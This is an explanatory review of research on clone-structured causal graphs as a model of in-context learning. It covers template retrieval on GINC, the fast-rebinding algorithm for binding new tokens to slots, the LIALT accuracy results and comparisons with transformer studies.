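Swaminathan and colleagues trained a clone-structured causal graph on GINC with 50 clones per token, using 100 rounds of expectation-maximisation and a pseudocount of 0.01. The learned graph had five clusters of states, one for each concept. They gave it the opening tokens of the prompt `o y w r m r o y aj` and looked at how the probability was distributed over the states. After two tokens, it was widely spread. With more tokens, it narrowed to one cluster and then to particular states within it, much as in the hand-worked example.

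They also trained a graph with ten clones per token. This table gives the share of correct answers for both:

| Tokens per example | 50 clones, no examples | 50 clones, 1 to 64 examples | 10 clones, no examples | 10 clones, 1 to 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.534 | 0.441–0.468 | 0.509 | 0.351–0.369 |
| 5 | 0.927 | 0.883–0.927 | 0.682 | 0.627–0.654 |
| 8 | 0.969 | 0.968–0.978 | 0.696 | 0.676–0.694 |
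| 10 | 0.975 | 0.971–0.978 | 0.684 | 0.674–0.713 |

At lengths 8 and 10, the larger graph scores about 0.97 and the smaller one about 0.7, which may be because the smaller graph has too few states. An exact copy of the GINC generator needs one state for each combination of concept, entity and property, or 500 in total. The delimiter fills a whole column of the table, so it occurs with ten entities in each of five concepts and needs 50 clones. A token that fills three cells of the table needs 15. With only ten clones per token, the graph has to merge contexts that predict different things. Dedieu and colleagues note that spare clones can also help training by making it easier to escape poor solutions.

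Swaminathan and colleagues write that the clone graph matches the patterns Xie and colleagues found in transformers and LSTMs, and is slightly more accurate. The size of any improvement depends on the version of GINC. With 150 different tokens, the 12-layer transformer reached 98.4% and the LSTM 99.2%, which leaves little room for improvement. The patterns match only in part, because accuracy rises with the length of the examples in all three kinds of model but hardly depends on their number in the clone graph. Examples of length 3 lower the larger clone graph's score from 0.534 to between 0.44 and 0.47.

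### Why more examples did not help

To answer correctly, a model must identify both the concept and its current position within it, meaning the entity and the property. Earlier examples help identify the concept but not the current entity, because each example has a new one, so the model has to infer the entity from the unfinished example alone. That example has nine tokens at length 10 but only two at length 3. This is why a nine-token prompt with no earlier examples gives 0.975, while a 258-token prompt with 64 examples of length 3 gives 0.468.

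That explains why the examples help little, but not why they do harm at length 3. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the harm to the difference in form between training documents and prompts, and suggest that longer examples "overpower" it. They did not test this hypothesis separately, but it fits how GINC works. The entity usually stays the same across a delimiter in the training documents, but does so only one time in ten in a prompt. A graph that has learned the documents well will therefore carry the wrong entity into the next example, and two tokens may be too few to correct the mistake. A prompt with no examples has no earlier entity to carry over.

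Xie and colleagues saw a similar dip in transformers on a variant of GINC with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions. Accuracy fell with the first few examples but could recover as more were added. The clone graph's accuracy at length 3 had not recovered after 64 examples.

### Learning or recognition?

The graph scores 0.975 with no examples, which is hard to describe as learning from examples. Training supplied all five concepts, and both matrices stay fixed while the graph processes a GINC prompt, so the prompt can only move probability between existing states, which is a form of recognition. Swaminathan and colleagues similarly describe in-context learning on GINC as retrieving a concept that the prompt and the model share.

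Recognition also explains much of what larger models do. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that replacing the labels in example prompts with random ones barely hurt accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples helped mainly by showing the format, the kind of input and the possible labels. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls this *task recognition* and distinguishes it from *task learning*, in which a model learns a new mapping from the input-label pairs. For example, a model can recognise sentiment classification from movie reviews followed by "positive" or "negative", even if the labels are assigned at random.

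Pretrained transformers seem to both recognize tasks and learn them. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified separate attention heads for each. The recognition heads attend more to the labels in the examples, and the learning heads attend more to the new case.

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, show how one Bayesian predictor can produce both retrieval and learning. In their model, the training tasks are linear functions that fall into groups. Examples in a prompt change the probability of each group (retrieval) and shift the estimate of the function within each group (learning). Retrieval dominates at first, and learning takes over as the number of examples grows. If the first few examples point to the wrong group, the error rises before it falls. Lin and Lee also predicted that random labels would hurt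 performance once a prompt contained enough of them, and they observed this in several language models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4.

With its matrices frozen, the clone graph can only retrieve stored concepts. It cannot adjust them to fit the prompt, so unlike Lin and Lee's predictor, it cannot recover by learning.

### Concepts missing from training

The clearest sign that GINC tests recognition is that in-context learning fails on new concepts. It failed when Xie and colleagues gave a 4-layer transformer prompts from five random concepts that were not in its training data. Swaminathan and colleagues found the same for the clone graph, and report that the LSTM fails too. Xie and colleagues' theory does not cover this case, because it assumes that the prompt's concept appears in the training data.

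A new concept arranges familiar tokens in an unfamiliar way, so the graph lacks the transitions for it, and assigning different tokens to the graph's states would not add them. Retrieval alone also fails when a familiar pattern is filled with new tokens, because no state emits those tokens. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some new concepts if it learned content separately from operations such as copying and reordering, which is close to the idea of a template with slots.

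Five concepts may also be too few for a network to learn anything more general than those five. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes transformers trained on tasks that each correspond to a direction in space. The models failed on directions outside the training region when that region was narrow, but succeeded once the angle that set its size reached about 120°. This threshold was about the same for shallow and deep models.

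Pretrained language models, whose training data are far more varied, can go well beyond a fixed list of concepts. Dai and colleagues gave 12 of them, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, sequences from 75 synthetic hidden Markov models. The language models' only information about each process was the sequence in the prompt, which was up to 4,096 tokens long. In most settings, their predictions approached the best possible ones as the sequence grew.

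No single algorithm matched the language models in every setting. Dai and colleagues confidently ruled out only one candidate, full expectation-maximisation, which did much better than the language models on short sequences. Clone graphs use expectation-maximisation in a much more limited way when they bind new tokens, so the result leaves open whether language models bind tokens to slots. But it gives no reason to think they would use the same procedure as clone graphs.

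## How are tokens the model has never seen bound to the slots of a template?

A clone-structured causal graph with frozen matrices assigns zero probability to any prompt containing a new letter, because no hidden state emits that letter. Swaminathan and colleagues handle this with a procedure they call *fast rebinding*, which keeps the template {T, C} unchanged and changes which tokens some of the slots emit.

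Guntupalli and colleagues had already rebound slots in rooms by relearning the whole emission matrix for each new environment. Many situations don't require relearning all of it. A room with a new carpet still has the same wall colours, and a sentence with one new word still has plenty of old ones. Fast rebinding therefore changes only the slots whose predictions were wrong. Slots unrelated to the prompt keep their tokens for later.

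### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm takes a trained model {T, C, E⁰}, a prompt, a small pseudocount ε and a *surprise threshold*.

1. Add ε to every entry of the emission matrix and rescale each row to sum to 1. In this smoothed matrix Ẽ, every state can emit every token, though usually with a tiny probability, so a new letter no longer makes the whole prompt impossible.
2. Hide the token at each position in turn and predict it from all the others.
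3. If the actual token got a probability above the threshold, the model expected it. The clones of that token become *anchors*, which the algorithm will not rebind.
4. If the actual token was not expected but some other token was above the threshold, the clones of that other token become candidates for rebinding at this position. Clones that are anchors anywhere in the prompt are exempt.
5. Keep T fixed and use expectation-maximisation to update the emission rows of the candidates, and no others.

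The prediction in step 2 combines evidence from both sides of the hidden token:

P(Xₙ = j | all other tokens) ∝ Σᵢ fᵢ(n) · Ẽᵢⱼ · bᵢ(n)

Here fᵢ(n) is the probability of arriving in state i given the earlier tokens, and bᵢ(n) is the probability of the later tokens when starting from state i. Ordinary next-token prediction uses only fᵢ(n). Binding also uses bᵢ(n), so the model needs the whole prompt before it binds anything.

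The update in step 5 is

Eᵢⱼ = Σₙ 1[xₙ = j] · γᵢ(n) / Σₙ γᵢ(n)

where both sums run over the positions at which state i is a candidate. The belief γᵢ(n) is the probability, given the full prompt, that the path is in state i at position n, and 1[xₙ = j] equals 1 if the token there is j and 0 otherwise. So a state with a belief of 0.6 at a K and 0.2 at an M would afterwards emit K with probability 0.75 and M with probability 0.25.

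Swaminathan and colleagues set the threshold to 0.1 for lists and matrices and to 1/16 for English sentences, so a "confident" prediction can be fairly weak. With a low threshold, slots from several templates can be available at once. If three templates are equally likely and each predicts a different letter, each letter has a probability of about 1/3. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude all three, leaving no slot for the new token. At 0.1, as many as nine letters can qualify at one position. But a low threshold also produces more anchors. A token with a predicted probability of only 15% counts as expected, so nothing can be rebound at its position.

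Their example from ordinary language is the sentence "I wrote in a notebook using a dax". A model trained on English might predict "pen" or "pencil" at the end, so "dax" can bind to the clones of either. If the prompt also uses "pen" somewhere the model predicts it, the clones of "pen" are anchors, and "dax" can bind only to the clones of "pencil". Within this prompt, the "pencil" slot then emits "dax" instead of "pencil".

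### A worked example

Suppose a model has learned `[ A B C ] [ C B A ]` as a chain of ten states:

`[₁ → A₁ → B₁ → C₁ → ]₁ → [₂ → C₂ → B₂ → A₂ → ]₂`

The prompt is `[ K M P ] [`, which brings the total to eight different tokens. After smoothing with ε = 10⁻⁶, the value Swaminathan and colleagues use, A₁ emits A with probability 0.999993 and each of the other seven tokens with probability about 0.000001.

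The six tokens of the prompt can line up with the chain in five ways, depending on where the path starts. If it starts at `[₁`, all three brackets match and the three letters don't, so the probability is roughly (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. If it starts at any of the other four points, none of the six tokens match, and the probability is roughly 10⁻³⁶. The brackets therefore determine the prompt's position on the chain with near certainty, even when the algorithm hides any one token.

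| Position | Token | Prediction from the other tokens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [ | [ | anchor |
| 2 | K | A | the slot for A takes K |
| 3 | M | B | the slot for B takes M |
| 4 | P | C | the slot for C takes P |
| 5 | ] | ] | anchor |
| 6 | [ | [ | anchor |

After the update, the chain emits

`[ → K → M → P → ] → [ → P → M → K → ]`

The prompt ends at the second opening bracket, so the model continues with P M K and a closing bracket. The model has six new emission rows, two for each letter slot, and the same transitions as before.

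If followed literally, the published algorithm would fail at step 5, because it starts expectation-maximisation from the original matrix E⁰ without a pseudocount. No state in that matrix can emit K, so the beliefs would be undefined. This example takes the first beliefs from the smoothed matrix instead.

### How the clones in a slot stay together

The answer ends in K only because A₂ now emits K, but the path never visited A₂ during the prompt. K was bound at position 2, when the path was in A₁. The path could not have been in A₂ at that position, because it would have had only one more state to visit and the prompt has four more tokens. In their appendix, Swaminathan and colleagues write the update one row at a time, and for A₂ in this chain that formula gives 0/0.

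The missing step is in the earlier work on rooms, whose notation and update rule the appendix takes over. When Guntupalli and colleagues want to preserve the clone structure, they add up the beliefs of all the clones in a slot and give every clone the total:

γ̄ᵢ(n) = Σₖ γₖ(n), summed over all states k with C(k) = C(i)

At position 2, the pooled belief is about 1 for both A₁ and A₂, so the update assigns K to both. Swaminathan and colleagues do not restate this formula, but they require any new emission matrix to respect the clone structure and describe rebinding as adjusting all the clones at once, so they very probably pool the beliefs this way or do something equivalent.

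### Choosing a template and its bindings together

When the graph contains several templates, retrieval and binding depend on each other. Swaminathan and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg problem" on their conference poster.

The algorithm starts from anchors, such as brackets, to find which templates fit the prompt. The slides by Swaminathan and colleagues show a prompt that reverses the list r t g o s k and then, after a slash, gives a second list, x j d. The model has stored four operations: reversal, the two circular shifts, and returning the first item of a list. The brackets rule out returning the first item, because the training examples for that operation have a bare letter where the prompt has a second opening bracket. Reversal and the two shifts all remain because they have brackets in the same places. The algorithm then binds the new letters to the slots of all three templates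 at once.

A shorter prompt, `[ K M P ] [ P M K ]`, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Each template has three slots, one for each item of the list, and each slot meets one token in the list and one in the answer:

| Template | First slot | Second slot | Third slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | K and K | M and M | P and P |
| Forward shift | K and M | M and K | P and P |
| Backward shift | K and K | M and P | P and M |

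At first, the three templates are equally likely. The update gives each slot of the reversal template a single token with probability 1. In the forward shift, the first slot now emits K half the time and M half the time, and so does the second. When the model recomputes its beliefs, the reversal template explains the six letters with probability 1. Each shift has to get four uncertain emissions right, with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. Reversal's share rises from 1/3 to

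1 / (1 + 1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 0.89

Longer lists make the templates easier to tell apart. On the six-letter list from the slides, each shift has four slots with conflicting evidence and therefore eight uncertain emissions, which gives reversal a probability of about 99%. On a list of two items, all three operations produce the same answer, so the templates would stay tied.

More rounds of expectation-maximisation would change nothing here, because the update within each template divides by that template's own share, so the slots come out as before. This fits Swaminathan and colleagues' finding that one round was enough for the prompts they illustrate, and that running to convergence made little difference to accuracy overall. They also decoded the hidden states before any rebinding for two prompts, one that reversed a list and one that shifted it forward. The model's beliefs were identical for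 both, so retrieval alone could not distinguish the two operations.

The choice between templates also depends on pooling. Without it, each clone would learn the token at its own position, so the forward shift's first slot could emit K in the list and M in the answer, and all three templates would fit the prompt perfectly. Swaminathan and colleagues' best model usually finds the right operation from a single worked example, which is good evidence that their code pools the clones of a slot.

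However, pooling creates a problem when templates share a token, because the formal definition puts every clone of that token, anywhere in the graph, in the same slot. In the slides, the letter K is the fourth item in the training example for one shift and the second item in the example for the other. If a new prompt rebinds K, both templates have to accept the same new token in different places. In the table above, each template has its own slots, which avoids this problem. Swaminathan and colleagues drew their training lists at random from a shared vocabulary of 676 tokens, so overlaps must have been common, and they don't explain how the model handles them.

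### A second list with different tokens

The prompt in the slides ends with a second list, `[ x j d ]`, that the model has to reverse. Its letters are also new, and they differ from those in the first list. If both lists went through the same chain, r would appear in the first slot twice and x once, so the slot would emit r with probability 2/3. The second and third slots would favour t and g in the same way. The model would therefore answer g t r, from the first list, instead of the correct d j x.

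The model doesn't seem to make this mistake in practice. In the appendix, even a failed answer to a prompt about repeating every item twice contains only letters from the second list. But the slides show the rebound letters only for the first list, and the paper says only that the model infers the best binding and then applies it to the new input. Neither makes clear how one emission matrix can serve two lists.

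The graph may contain several copies of each template. Every training demonstration has ten examples of one operation, separated by slashes and filled with random tokens. A model could store these examples as separate chains, each with its own slots. The second list would then bind to a different chain from the first, and the transition across the slash would lead to another chain for the same operation. The learned graph has a loosely connected cluster of states for each operation, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

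### Completing the prompt

Once the emission matrix is in place, the model finds the most probable path through the prompt, as it does for GINC. It then moves from the last state of that path to the most probable next state, emits that state's most probable token, and repeats until it emits a delimiter such as the slash.

This rule chooses one step at a time, so it can miss the best overall continuation. Suppose a state leads to X with probability 0.6 and to Y with probability 0.4. If X then splits evenly between two continuations and Y has only one, the rule chooses X, although the best two-step continuation goes through Y (0.4 against 0.3). In a correctly learned reversal circuit this makes no difference, because only one route leads on from the middle bracket. Errors in the learned transitions matter more. In one published failure, the model was supposed to shift a list of six letters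 forward, but it kept producing the same wrong list and never reached the slash.

Rebinding can't repair such errors, since it doesn't change the transitions. In the first version of their paper, Swaminathan and colleagues suggest a converse operation that keeps the emissions fixed and rebinds the connections between clones. A prompt could then connect the end of a familiar instruction to a different operation, so that, for example, "reverse the list" triggers a shift instead of a reversal. They leave the details for future work.

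### Is it in-context learning if the parameters change?

Brown and colleagues' definition of in-context learning allows no parameter updates. Under that definition, a clone graph that rebinds its slots is doing a small amount of training on the prompt, using the same method that was used to build the graph, expectation-maximisation.

Swaminathan and colleagues call this "only a superficial difference". Rebinding takes a few rounds and changes few rows, so a program could *unroll* the rounds into successive stages of one longer computation and produce the same output. The rebound rows would then be intermediate results passed from stage to stage, like the activations of a neural network, while T, C and E⁰ stayed fixed.

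As a point about definitions, this seems right. The rebound matrix depends only on the prompt and on quantities that training has fixed, so whether it counts as a parameter or as an intermediate result is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make the same kind of translation in the opposite direction. They consider an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention layer's output for a token without the context, and let δ be what the context adds to it. Removing the context and changing the weights by

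ΔW = W δ aᵀ / ‖a‖²

leaves the output exactly as it was, because (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). A transformer that reads a prompt is in this sense equivalent to one that has no prompt and slightly different weights. The result holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network, so it is no evidence that transformers use templates. The change ΔW also depends on which token the network is processing, whereas rebinding produces one emission matrix for the whole prompt.

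A result about Gaussian mixtures suggests, but doesn't prove, that a transformer could carry out the unrolled procedure. In a Gaussian mixture, each data point comes from one of several bell-shaped clusters, and the task is to estimate their centres. *Transformers as Unsupervised Learning Algorithms* (Chen, Wu and Fang, 2025) proves that, for this task, a transformer with fixed weights can approximate L rounds of expectation-maximisation with a number of layers proportional to L. The proof relies on the fact that attention computes weighted averages. The rebinding update also averages the tokens at a state's candidate positions, weighted by γᵢ(n), so an attention head with those weights could in principle compute a rebound row. But the points in a Gaussian mixture are unordered and have no slots to share, so the proof doesn't cover rebinding. It also doesn't show that training would lead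 a transformer to this solution.

A small transformer can at least use an emission matrix that it has seen only in the prompt. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained one with 2.7 million parameters on hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. Every sequence came from a new model and began with a header that encoded its transition and emission matrices. The transformer's predictions were almost identical to the exact ones, with an average divergence of 0.00011 nats. Because the header supplied the matrices, this task tests whether a network with fixed weights can apply a new binding, but does not test the harder task of inferring one from examples.

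In another of their tasks, the prompt listed 16 random pairs of tokens, and the model had to give the partners of three of those tokens. The transformer answered every question correctly, while an LSTM was right 0.5% of the time, no better than chance. The transformer clearly linked tokens to one another in its activations, but it had no template to fill and had seen all the tokens in training.

### The conjecture about transformers

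Swaminathan and colleagues conjecture that transformers, too, learn in context through templates. They offer no construction and no experiment on a transformer, and they write in their poster that they "reason by analogy". In their sketch, a clone graph retains only its current hidden state, so a slot has to store its token in the emission matrix. A transformer keeps the whole prompt available, along with information about each token's position, so it can look a token up at its position in the prompt.

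In the sketch, each layer contains many templates. Some depend on the positions of tokens, some on their content, and some on both. The network compares these templates with the prompt at many offsets, and the combination that best predicts the prompt so far determines which earlier token reaches the output.

In an example from Swaminathan and colleagues, the prompt first shows the list A B C D turned into a list with two copies of each item. It then gives a longer list, P Q R S T, and the first P of its answer. The next two tokens should be P and Q. Counting brackets, the first B in the first answer comes seven places after the B in the original list. A template that always copied from seven places back would get that B right, but in the second answer it would produce R instead of Q, because the second list is one item longer. The template has to use content, in this case the brackets, to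 find the right list, and then use position to count from there. Swaminathan and colleagues argue that earlier explanations, including Bayesian inference and implicit gradient descent, do not distinguish the role of position from that of content.

If transformers work like this, they may differ from clone graphs in more than superficial ways. A template that points to a place in the prompt doesn't have to store the token found there. Two lists with different letters would not compete for the same slot, because the template could point into whichever list came last. Such a transformer would have templates and slots in the general account's sense, but it would have no equivalent of a rebound emission matrix, and it could fail on different prompts than a clone graph does.

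*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) is an early attempt to find the two components in pretrained models, and it cites the rebinding proposal as conceptually similar. Kim used activation patching on nine language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Patching the output of a late multilayer perceptron transferred the type of task from one prompt to another, for example from naming a person's sport to naming a food. Patching the whole residual stream transferred a particular pair, such as "Tim" and "basketball", in 62% of cases. Kim uses "binding" to mean linking an input to its output, so the experiment doesn't test whether a token can fill a slot in a larger pattern. The result for pairs is also hard to interpret, because in one of the models Kim applied the patch after layer 22 of 24, at the position where the model gives its answer, and the residual stream may already contain the answer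 by then.

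## How well does slot binding work when it is tested on new tokens?

The best clone-structured causal graph gives about nine correct answers out of ten on lists and matrices made entirely of new tokens. Swaminathan and colleagues measured this with LIALT (Language Instructed Algorithm Learning Tasks), a synthetic dataset they built. They also tested rebinding on five unfamiliar English words.

### The LIALT dataset

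The training set demonstrates 13 algorithms, nine for lists and four for matrices. The list algorithms do the following:

- return the first, second or third item (three algorithms)
- reverse the list
- write every item twice
- keep every other item, starting with the first or the second (two algorithms)
- shift the list one place forward or backward (two algorithms)

The matrix algorithms return the diagonal, swap rows and columns, return the entry in the second row and second column, or roll the columns one place to the right, so that the last column becomes the first.

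Each algorithm has five differently worded instructions, such as "flip the list" and "mirror the list" for reversal. Each instruction has 20 demonstrations, and each demonstration consists of the instruction and ten input-output examples. That makes 1,300 demonstrations and 13,000 examples, or 1,000 examples per algorithm. A demonstration begins like this:

`flip the list / [ KD WU PA ] [ PA WU KD ] / [`

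Lists have three to six items, and matrices are 2 × 2 or 3 × 3. Each item is a random choice from 676 tokens, one for each pair of capital letters. There are about 309 million possible lists of three items, so a model would gain almost nothing by memorising whole lists.

Each of the two test sets has 100 prompts, and all the list and matrix items are new to the model. The published prompts use single characters, such as S, E and J, as items. In the first set, each prompt has an instruction from the training set and one input, so the model can use familiar words to find a template and then put the new items into its slots. In the second set, each prompt has only a worked example and a second input, so the model has to infer the operation from tokens it has never seen. The two inputs can differ in length. In one prompt, the example has three items written twice, and the second input is a list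 of six.

The scoring is strict. In one case the model produced the correct answer, `[ F P W ]`, but then kept repeating it and never reached the closing slash. Swaminathan and colleagues list this as a failure.

### Accuracy and capacity

Swaminathan and colleagues trained models with four over-allocation ratios, or numbers of clones per context. This table gives the share of correct answers after one round of rebinding, with 95% confidence intervals:

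| Prompts | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.3 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an instruction | 0.00 | 0.20 ± 0.08 | 0.54 ± 0.10 | 0.89 ± 0.06 |
| With an example | 0.00 | 0.09 ± 0.06 | 0.49 ± 0.10 | 0.91 ± 0.06 |

At a ratio of 0.1, ten contexts have to share one clone on average, and the model answers none of the 200 prompts correctly. At a ratio of 1, there should be roughly enough clones to keep the contexts apart, yet the model still fails about half the time. Raising the ratio to 3 removes most of the remaining errors. Swaminathan and colleagues argue that spare capacity helps the training procedure find complex circuits, which would explain why a model benefits from more clones than it needs. They also call this dependence on capacity a sign of emergence, although results at four ratios show only roughly how accuracy rises.

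The largest model did about equally well on both test sets. This supports the template account, because the example prompts require the model to choose a template and bind its slots at the same time.

### Easy and hard tasks

Results varied widely between tasks, which the average does not show. At a ratio of 0.3, the model could return only single items and matrix diagonals, and it did neither reliably.

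| Task | Instruction, 0.3 | Instruction, 1 | Instruction, 3 | Example, 0.3 | Example, 1 | Example, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 0.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second item | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Third item | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reverse | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Write every item twice | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
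| Every other item, from the first | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Every other item, from the second | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Shift forward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Shift backward | 0.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Matrix diagonal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Swap rows and columns | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
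| Roll columns | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Matrix entry | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Returning an item is easy for a clone graph because the answer is one token long and, for lists, comes from the same slot regardless of the list's length. A reversal circuit needs a separate closing bracket for each length, but a circuit that returns the second item can use one bracket for all of them. This doesn't explain why the smallest model in the table that got anything right could return the second item but never the first, and Swaminathan and colleagues do not explain it.

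Rolling the columns of a matrix remained hard even for the largest model, which scored 0.17 with instructions and 0.50 with examples. Answer length can't be the whole reason, because the same model always swapped rows and columns correctly, and those answers are just as long. With instructions, rolling columns and shifting lists forward account for nine of the model's 11 errors. The two operations are closely related, since rolling the columns shifts every row forward. But the model made no errors when shifting lists backward, which should be about as hard as shifting them forward. The difference may simply come from how this one training run turned out.

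There are too few prompts per task to settle such questions. The published standard errors imply that most tasks had between six and ten prompts in each test set, and that the task of writing every item twice had only four prompts with instructions. The two scores for rolling columns correspond to one correct answer out of six and four out of eight. For four out of eight, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 84%. Even a perfect score is inconclusive, because a model that succeeds on 70% of prompts would get eight out of eight in about one test in 17.

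The overall scores are much more reliable, but their confidence intervals cover only the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. Swaminathan and colleagues report one model per ratio, so their results do not show how much accuracy would vary between training runs with different random starting values.

### Where the errors come from

Swaminathan and colleagues report eight failures and attribute them mainly to flaws in the learned graph. In four of them, the model retrieved the wrong template for the instruction. Three of these prompts asked for a reversal, but the model wrote every item twice, so `[ S E J ]` became `[ S S E E J J ]`. In the fourth, the model should have written every other item starting with the first, but it started with the second. All four answers had the new letters in the correct slots of the wrong template, so the error was in retrieval rather than binding.

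The suspected cause is the slash, which separates an instruction from the first input and also one example from the next. The wording of the instructions could add to the problem, because "flip the list" and "clone each element in the list" both end with "the list" followed by a slash. If the two paths share a clone of any of these tokens, the model loses the information about which instruction it has read. The largest model made no mistakes on reversal instructions, so at least the three reversal failures must come from smaller models.

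In the other four cases, the model had learned the template itself incorrectly. When it had to write six items twice, it wrote the second and third items only once each. When it had to roll the columns of a 2 × 2 matrix, it wrote two opening brackets and then the word "get". That word appears in only one training instruction, "get the transposed matrix", so the path had apparently jumped from the middle of an answer into an instruction for another task.

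None of the eight printed failures looks like a binding error, in which the right template has the wrong tokens in its slots. This fits the view that binding is fairly easy once the template is right. Swaminathan and colleagues don't report a test of familiar tokens in new lists, which would make the comparison more complete. That test might be harder than one with new tokens, because a familiar token is also associated with the places in the graph where it occurred during training.

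### What rebinding adds

One round of updates does nearly as well as running the procedure until it converges. For the largest model, convergence leaves accuracy at 0.89 with instructions and raises it from 0.91 to 0.93 with examples, through two more correct answers on writing every item twice. At a ratio of 0.3, convergence lowers accuracy from 0.20 to 0.16 with instructions, because the model gets wrong all four diagonals it had gotten right after one round, and raises it from 0.09 to 0.11 with examples.

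Without rebinding, the model must fail every LIALT prompt because it cannot produce the new tokens. It also failed to find the right template for the two prompts that Swaminathan and colleagues illustrate, one for reversal and one for forward shift. After one round of rebinding, it completed both correctly. This supports their argument that retrieval alone, which was enough for GINC, cannot explain success on LIALT, but they give no figure for the whole test set.

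The model learns its transitions in training, but Swaminathan and colleagues wrote the rebinding procedure by hand, and the clone structure that keeps a slot's states together is part of the model's definition. The LIALT results therefore show that templates with explicit binding are sufficient for this kind of generalisation, but not that a network trained only to predict the next token would develop such a procedure.

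### The "dax" test

Psychologists use invented words such as "dax" to study how people learn a new word from very little exposure. Swaminathan and colleagues adapted the idea for a clone graph trained on PreCo, a large collection of English text annotated to show which expressions refer to the same thing. They replaced a word in a sentence with one that was not in the model's training data, ran the rebinding procedure, and then had the model fill a blank in another sentence.

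| Original word | New word | Sentence with the new word | Blank filled with the new word |
|---|---|---|---|
| warming | heating | "make global heating worse" | "global ___ may be a big problem" |
| winners | victors | "victors receive a new computer" | "contest ___ will be announced" |
| planets | terras | "life on other terras" | "seven other ___ also go around the sun" |
| artificial | AG | "the field of AG intelligence" | "dangerous in this ___ intelligence progress" |
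| bikes | cycles | "most people ride cycles to school" | "people ride their ___ around the world" |

The model filled all five blanks with the new word. To do so, it first had to infer from a single sentence which old word the new one could replace, which is impressive for a graph trained on ordinary English. Filling the blanks after that is easier than it looks. Once the slot for "planets" emits "terras", the model will write "terras" wherever it would have written "planets", so it can fill the blank if it has already learned that planets go around the sun.

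The new word also inherits everything about the old one and replaces it for the duration of the prompt. A child who learns "terra" can keep using "planet" and can learn that the two differ. To represent a word that resembles "planet" in some respects but not others, the clone graph would have to split a slot's emissions between several tokens. The five cases don't test this limitation, because each new word is a direct substitute for an old one.

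The test is best read as a demonstration that rebinding can work on natural language, since five displayed successes do not give a success rate. Swaminathan and colleagues don't explain how they chose the words or say whether the sentences with blanks resembled sentences in the training text.

*A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) describes a more demanding test for neural language models. An invented verb, "pilked", appears in a single sentence, with some preceding context, in one of two related constructions, like "she gave me the book" and "she gave the book to me". The test then measures the probability the model assigns to a set of sentences that use the verb in the other construction. The model has to extend the verb to a construction it has not seen the verb in, whereas the clone graph only had to reuse a slot.

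### Beyond the trained algorithms

LIALT varies the tokens and keeps almost everything else the same. All 13 test algorithms appear in the training set, the lists and matrices stay within the sizes used in training, and the instructions are worded exactly as they were in training. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that a clone graph could follow instructions that differ significantly from those in training, but LIALT doesn't test this. No prompt combines two operations, such as reversing a list and then returning its second item.

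No other group seems to have published a rerun of LIALT. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (Noviello, Beger and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest later test of a clone graph on a similar task. It applied a graph with 100 clones to SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. One command can contain several nested operations. The graph did not meaningfully solve any of SCAN's train-test splits.

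Noviello and colleagues trace the failure to the separator between each command and its answer. The path passes through a single clone of the separator, which carries all the information the model keeps about the command, so a graph can distinguish only as many commands as it has separator clones. LIALT largely avoids this problem because it has 13 operations and only a few input sizes, whereas combining operations multiplies the number of cases.

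Noviello and colleagues had more success when they used the clone graph for only part of the task. In their hybrid system, MIRAGE, a clone graph decodes simple demonstrations, and a separate procedure compares the decoded demonstrations to extract rules with variables. A transformer with 1.19 million parameters then applies the rules one step at a time. MIRAGE scored 99.6% on the full SCAN task, but a rule extractor that used no clone graph performed equally well, so the score is better evidence for explicit rules with variables than for clone graphs. The system also depends heavily on having the right rules, as accuracy fell to 0.065% when the researchers randomly shifted the boundaries of each rule's arguments by one or two positions.

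### Similar tests on transformers

Swaminathan and colleagues report no results for a transformer trained on LIALT, so it is unclear whether the clone graph does better or worse than a transformer would. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) reports a fairly similar experiment, in which six basic sequence models, including a transformer, were trained from scratch to fill a template after one example. All six generalised poorly to symbols they had not seen in that role, although they had seen those symbols in training prompts where the task was only to repeat a single symbol. The transformer did have modest success with seven-part prompts after training on prompts with one, two and four parts.

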